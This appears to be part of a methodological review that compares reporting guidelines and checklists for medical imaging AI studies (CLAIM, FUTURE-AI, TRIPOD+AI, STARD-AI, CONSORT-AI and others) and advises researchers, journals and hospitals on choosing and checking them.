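A completed form can make a paper look better than it is. Most authors who said they followed CLAIM gave readers no way to check, and the claims of the few who did often failed when checked. Blanco and colleagues suspected in 2018 that simply having a form falsely reassures editors and reviewers. The later trial at *BMJ Open* fits this suspicion. All 24 manuscripts had a form and passed the first editorial screening with about half of the core items poorly reported.

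Longer checklists make the problem worse, because an author who has to answer 44 questions at the end of a long submission process has good reason to tick the boxes quickly. Hair and colleagues conclude that guideline developers should prefer fewer items, chosen for their importance and for how well assessors agree on them, but the 2024 update of CLAIM made the list slightly longer.

The evidence supports both cases because they describe different uses of the same list. Forms that authors complete alone have added little, but having a trained person compare the form with the paper seems to help a lot. The obstacle is time, since the expert at *BMJ Open* spent an average of 87 minutes checking eight items in each manuscript. At that rate, checking all 44 items of CLAIM would take about eight hours. A journal that reviewed 200 imaging AI papers a year would need 1,600 hours, roughly a full-time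 post, but only 290 hours if it checked eight items per paper. It could reasonably start with items where poor reporting can hide a worthless result, such as the level of data separation and the flow of patients.

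## How to choose between CLAIM, FUTURE-AI and other guidelines

Comparing a completed checklist with a manuscript does little good if the authors picked the wrong checklist. Many authors find the choice hard, partly because journals often mention reporting guidelines in general terms without explaining how to select one, according to *Strategies to improve the quality of reporting nursing research*. In most cases, imaging AI teams can choose based on what they are producing, what kind of study they are running, and what the journal or funder requires.

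### What the team is producing

| Product | Document to use | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| A research paper | A reporting guideline, such as CLAIM | Choose it before collecting data, complete it while writing |
| A tool for use on patients | FUTURE-AI | At the first design meeting |
| A decision to buy or install a tool | FUTURE-AI's deployment recommendations and an evaluation framework for hospitals | Before signing the contract |
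| A review of published models | A risk-of-bias tool, such as PROBAST+AI | While planning the review |

One project often yields several of these products. Most imaging teams that want doctors to use their model need FUTURE-AI from the design stage and a reporting guideline when they publish. They should still choose the reporting guideline early, because some items depend on records that nobody can reconstruct later, such as each radiologist's separate labels.

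A team that compares two network designs on a public dataset, with no plan for clinical use, can use CLAIM alone. If its paper recommends the model for clinical use, the team should also have followed the 13 practices that the FUTURE-AI consortium highly recommends even for proof-of-concept tools.

FUTURE-AI is poorly suited as a form to submit with a paper, because its questions are about the tool rather than the paper. Klontzas nevertheless includes it among the checklists available for AI papers in his editorial on compulsory checklists.

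### What kind of study it is

*Ten simple rules for developing a reporting appraisal tool* (2026) recommends finding a reporting guideline by specifying the field, study type and study design, then searching a database such as the EQUATOR Network's for the closest match. In imaging AI, a study's main claim is usually enough to identify the guideline. CLAIM applies if the researchers claim to have built a model that finds lung nodules, and STARD-AI applies if they claim that an existing product finds 90% of nodules. TRIPOD+AI applies to a claim to estimate a patient's risk of relapse, and CONSORT-AI to a claim that patients did better when radiologists used the software.

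| Reporting guideline | Current version | Kind of study |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | July 2024, replacing the 2020 version | Building and testing a model for medical images |
| TRIPOD+AI | April 2024, replacing TRIPOD 2015 | Building or testing a model that estimates the probability of a present or future condition, by regression or machine learning |
| STARD-AI | September 2025 | Measuring how accurately an AI test detects a condition, against a reference standard |
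| SPIRIT-AI | September 2020 | The protocol of a clinical trial of an AI tool |
| CONSORT-AI | September 2020 | The results of a randomised trial of an AI tool |
| DECIDE-AI | May 2022 | The first small-scale use of an AI tool in real clinical care |
| CLEAR | 2023 | Radiomics |
| TRIPOD-LLM | January 2025, with continuing updates | Building or testing a language model for healthcare |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | First published in 2024 | Measuring the accuracy of a language model, with a short list of minimum items |
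| REFINE | February 2026 | Medical research on foundation models and language models, including imaging |

Surveys of guidelines go out of date quickly, so authors should check the dates themselves. Park and Suh correctly listed STARD-AI as unfinished in June 2024. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) then published it as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, which the EQUATOR Network dates to 15 September 2025. Yet in October 2026, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* still described it as in development.

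Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues wrote CONSORT-AI in 2020 as an extension of CONSORT 2010, the guideline for reporting trials, which the CONSORT group replaced in 2025. SPIRIT, the guideline for trial protocols, also has a 2025 edition. Researchers running a new trial should use the 2025 editions together with the AI items, which still follow the older editions' numbering.

Many studies match more than one row of the table. Barioni and colleagues recommend choosing the main guideline by the study's central objective and treating the others as additions. They also suggest pairings for dental imaging, such as STARD-AI with CLAIM for diagnostic accuracy studies. These are their judgement, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested the pairings on a sample of published studies.

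Park and Suh write that radiologists generally consider CLAIM the most effective reporting guideline for their field. Park helped to write the 2024 version, so his praise counts for less than an outsider's. Ochman and colleagues, who had no part in it, used AGREE II, a tool for judging guidelines, to rate 16 guidance documents on AI in imaging. They recommended four without changes: CLAIM 2024, CLEAR, the explanatory companion to CLEAR, and a position statement on heart imaging. But they did not score guidelines for healthcare in general, so their ratings can't show that CLAIM is better than TRIPOD+AI or STARD-AI.

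### What journals require

Most imaging journals leave the choice of an AI guideline to authors. Koçak, Keleş and Köse (2024), in *Meta-research on reporting guidelines for artificial intelligence*, read the author instructions of 98 imaging journals in September 2023, all from the top half of the field by impact factor. Only five named an AI guideline. Three named CLAIM, one named PRIME (for heart imaging) and one named CLAMP (for medical physics). Three of the five journals required a completed form.

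The same journals rarely required a checklist for AI studies but were much firmer about older guidelines. Seventy-five named at least one general guideline, most often CONSORT, and 36 required authors to submit the completed checklist.

Current journal policy on reporting guidelines can be mild. The European Society of Radiology's *Article Types*, which gives author instructions for *European Radiology*, says that following CLAIM is "strongly recommended" for AI papers. The society's *Original Article* page for a sister journal, *European Radiology Experimental*, has the same wording. *European Radiology*'s *Submission Guidelines* require authors to upload a title page, the main text, a disclosure paragraph and, since January 2025, a graphical abstract for original articles. The journal will not send a manuscript to reviewers without the disclosure paragraph, but the guidelines do not list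 a reporting checklist among the required documents.

The Radiological Society of North America, which publishes *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, promotes the checklist to authors on RSNA's *AI Publications* page.

Journals give reviewers even less direction. Koçak, Keleş and Köse found instructions for reviewers at only 16 of the 98 journals. Only *European Radiology*'s mentioned an AI guideline, mainly to have reviewers check whether authors had supplied the CLAIM form.

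The European Society of Radiology's instructions also recommend STARD for diagnostic accuracy studies, STROBE for observational studies and CONSORT for randomised trials, so an AI paper can fall under two recommendations. STARD-AI builds on STARD, so a completed STARD-AI form should be enough for a journal that names only STARD, but it is safer to ask the editor.

Word limits are a practical obstacle. *European Radiology* allows 3,000 words for the main text of an original article, which is about 68 words for each of CLAIM's 44 items. Authors will have to put details such as the hyperparameters in the supplementary material and give its page numbers on the CLAIM form.

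If a journal requires a particular form, authors should complete it and, if another guideline suits their study better, use that one privately to check for gaps. Funders may also set conditions, such as registering a trial or sharing data. The team needs to read these before enrolling patients, because it may be impossible to ask participants for consent to data sharing later.

### Six cases

A team that collects old chest CT scans from its hospital's archive and trains a model to mark lung nodules should complete CLAIM. Most of the paper will be about how the team gathered and labelled the scans, divided the patients and trained the model, and CLAIM covers these steps in detail. For a study that measures how well an AI system detects disease, Barioni and colleagues would put STARD-AI first and add CLAIM. That order suits a study of a finished product, where the main questions are which patients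 took the test and what the reference standard was. If the lung nodule team hopes its model will be used, it should also follow FUTURE-AI from the start.

For a radiomics model, such as one that uses texture measurements from MRI scans to predict whether a tumour will respond to chemotherapy, the right checklist is CLEAR, which covers how features are extracted and selected. Barioni and colleagues instead name the Radiomics Quality Score as the main resource, although they describe it as a tool for assessing methods. Reviewers can use that score or the newer METRICS to grade the study, but readers can't learn from a score alone what the team did.

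This radiomics model also makes a prediction, so the team should read what TRIPOD+AI covers on calibration. A good AUC doesn't guarantee that predicted risks match real ones. If a model gives every patient half their true risk, the patients stay in the same order and the AUC doesn't change. But a doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would miss patients whose true risk is between 20% and 40%.

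The organisers of a randomised screening trial should use SPIRIT-AI to report the protocol, before the first participant enrols, and CONSORT-AI to report the results. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items to the general protocol guideline and CONSORT-AI adds 14 to the general trial guideline.

CLAIM would be the wrong checklist for the trial because it focuses on the model, while the trial's result depends on what people did with the model's output. Ochman and colleagues point to MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, in which the software affected both cancer detection and radiologists' workload. In MASAI, one radiologist read most mammograms and two read those with the highest AI risk scores. A clinic using the same software with a different threshold for the second reading could get different results,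 so readers need to know the threshold and the reading procedure as much as the model's AUC. The earlier study in which the developers built and tested the model should still be reported in its own paper, using CLAIM.

A hospital about to install a tool has no paper to write and so needs no reporting guideline. It should work through the seven deployment recommendations in FUTURE-AI, starting with local testing. The test needs enough patients with the disease. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points either way, a hospital needs:

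1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138 patients with the disease

In a screening programme where 10 in every 1,000 people have cancer, that means scans from 13,800 people. A hospital can shorten the work by drawing known cancers from its archive, but it then needs a separate test on ordinary patients to see how many false alarms the tool raises in practice.

FUTURE-AI is less helpful for judging whether a tool is worth its price. *ESR Essentials* recommends that hospitals consider only tools with a transparent assessment of their effect on a specific workflow, including the effect of local patients and scanning protocols. It describes RADAR, a framework with seven levels of evidence. The lowest levels cover whether the tool works reliably and accurately. Cost-effectiveness comes at level six, because there is no point in calculating it for an inaccurate tool. When *ESR Essentials* appeared in December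 2024, nobody had yet based a study on RADAR.

Another option is the Canadian Association of Radiologists' 24-item framework, which Ochman and colleagues include in their review. It covers practical effects such as how long radiologists take to issue reports, scanner use and staff satisfaction. Ochman and colleagues also suggest that a hospital committee of clinicians, informatics specialists and safety staff choose tools, oversee local testing and keep monitoring performance after installation. If the hospital later wants to publish its first months of experience, DECIDE-AI is the guideline to use. Park and Suh place it between the guidelines for building a model and those for large trials.

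The choice is less settled for a language model that drafts radiology reports, because three guidelines overlap. TRIPOD-LLM should be the main guideline. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* emphasises human oversight and performance on the specific task, and both matter when a radiologist corrects every draft. It is a "living guideline" that its developers keep updating, so authors should note the date of the version they used. MI-CLEAR-LLM is a useful minimum for a small study that only measures accuracy. REFINE suits a team whose model reads the images itself, and such a team also needs CLAIM's items on the reference standard and the level of data separation. CHART does not fit this use because it covers chatbots that summarise evidence or give clinical advice.

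A hospital can't decide whether to use the model from its error rate alone. Suppose 2% of the drafts contain a serious error and radiologists catch four out of five of these. In a department that issues 100,000 reports a year, 400 wrong reports would still reach patients' doctors. The department would need to compare that figure with the number of serious errors its radiologists make without the model. This requires studying radiologists as they work with the drafts, first in a small study reported using DECIDE-AI, and ideally in a randomised trial later.

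A systematic review of published models needs a risk-of-bias tool, not an average CLAIM score. PROBAST+AI, published in March 2025, has 16 questions on how researchers developed a prediction model and 18 on how they evaluated it. Reviewers also use it to judge whether the patients and setting match the review's question. For studies that measure the accuracy of a finished test, QUADAS-2 may fit better. Reviewers can use CLAIM to show which details the studies leave out, and they should complete the PRISMA checklist for their own paper.

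Reviewers using PROBAST need to plan for disagreement between raters. *AID-RT* describes a study in which six researchers independently scored ten radiotherapy papers with the TRIPOD and PROBAST guidelines and agreed no better than chance. They did so before anyone could have had much practice with PROBAST+AI, so the new version may do better. Even so, at least two people should rate every study, practise on a few papers first and publish their separate answers, because one reader's ratings are weak evidence about which models to trust.

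### Whether there are too many guidelines

Zrubka, Kovacs and colleagues found 24 guidelines for medical AI studies by February 2023. *Reporting guidelines in medical artificial intelligence* counted 26 up to 2023, and Ochman and colleagues found 16 for imaging alone by October 2025. Researchers disagree about whether having so many guidelines helps authors.

*AI Reporting Guidelines: How to Select the Best One for Your Research* (2023), by Klontzas, Gatti, Tejani and Kahn, who all later co-wrote the 2024 update of CLAIM, was an early attempt to help authors choose. It matched guidelines to a study's aims and methods. According to Barioni and colleagues' summary, it found that no single guideline was enough for every study and that authors would often need several. In September 2026, Barioni and colleagues adapted this advice to dental imaging and added newer guidelines such as STARD-AI.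 They describe the guidelines as additive rather than competing, and tell reviewers not to treat the use of several as a weakness in a study.

The argument for specialised guidelines is sound but limited. A radiomics paper needs to cover questions about feature extraction that are irrelevant to a randomised trial. A short general list would avoid irrelevant questions only by leaving out details needed to repeat a particular kind of study.

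Combining guidelines adds work and repetition. A radiomics team that completed CLEAR, CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI would face 129 items (58 + 44 + 27) for one paper and would describe its data sources, patients and funding three times. The evidence on checklists gives little reason to expect that the team would fill in three forms as carefully as one, or that an editor would check them all.

*MAIC–10 brief quality checklist for publications using artificial intelligence and medical images* (Cerdá-Alberich, Solana and colleagues, 2023) offers a shorter checklist of ten items, few enough that an editor could realistically check them in every manuscript. But it is too short to replace CLAIM for authors, who need reminders about the details they are likely to forget.

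Other proposals since 2023 focus on how guidelines are used rather than how many there are. Klontzas wants journals to have authors choose a suitable checklist before they write, require the completed checklist before peer review starts, and have reviewers compare it with the text. This would help more than another guideline, provided that journals can find reviewers with the time to do this. *Reporting checklists* calls for more worked examples, online versions and approved translations of CLAIM, but says it is unclear whether endorsement by journals improves the papers. The EQUATOR Network has a decision tree and an online tool, the EQUATOR Wizard, to help authors choose a guideline. The tree dates from 2016, four years before the first version of CLAIM.

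Ochman and colleagues want future guidance to integrate reporting with clinical usefulness, safety and monitoring after installation, partly because they found no imaging-specific document that covers the whole path from development to monitoring. The gap is narrower than it appears, because FUTURE-AI, which they did not assess, covers the path from design to monitoring. A single document for everything would be longer than any existing one, and the author of a laboratory study could not answer its questions about monitoring. It would also bring back the confusion between describing a study and running a tool.

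The trial guidelines are a better model. CONSORT has one core list for all randomised trials, and researchers running AI trials add the 14 items of CONSORT-AI, so they describe their participants and funding only once. Imaging AI could have a similar core list, with short additions for radiomics, prediction and language models. Until it does, researchers will save time by completing only the checklist that best matches their paper's main claim and reading the others for what it leaves out.
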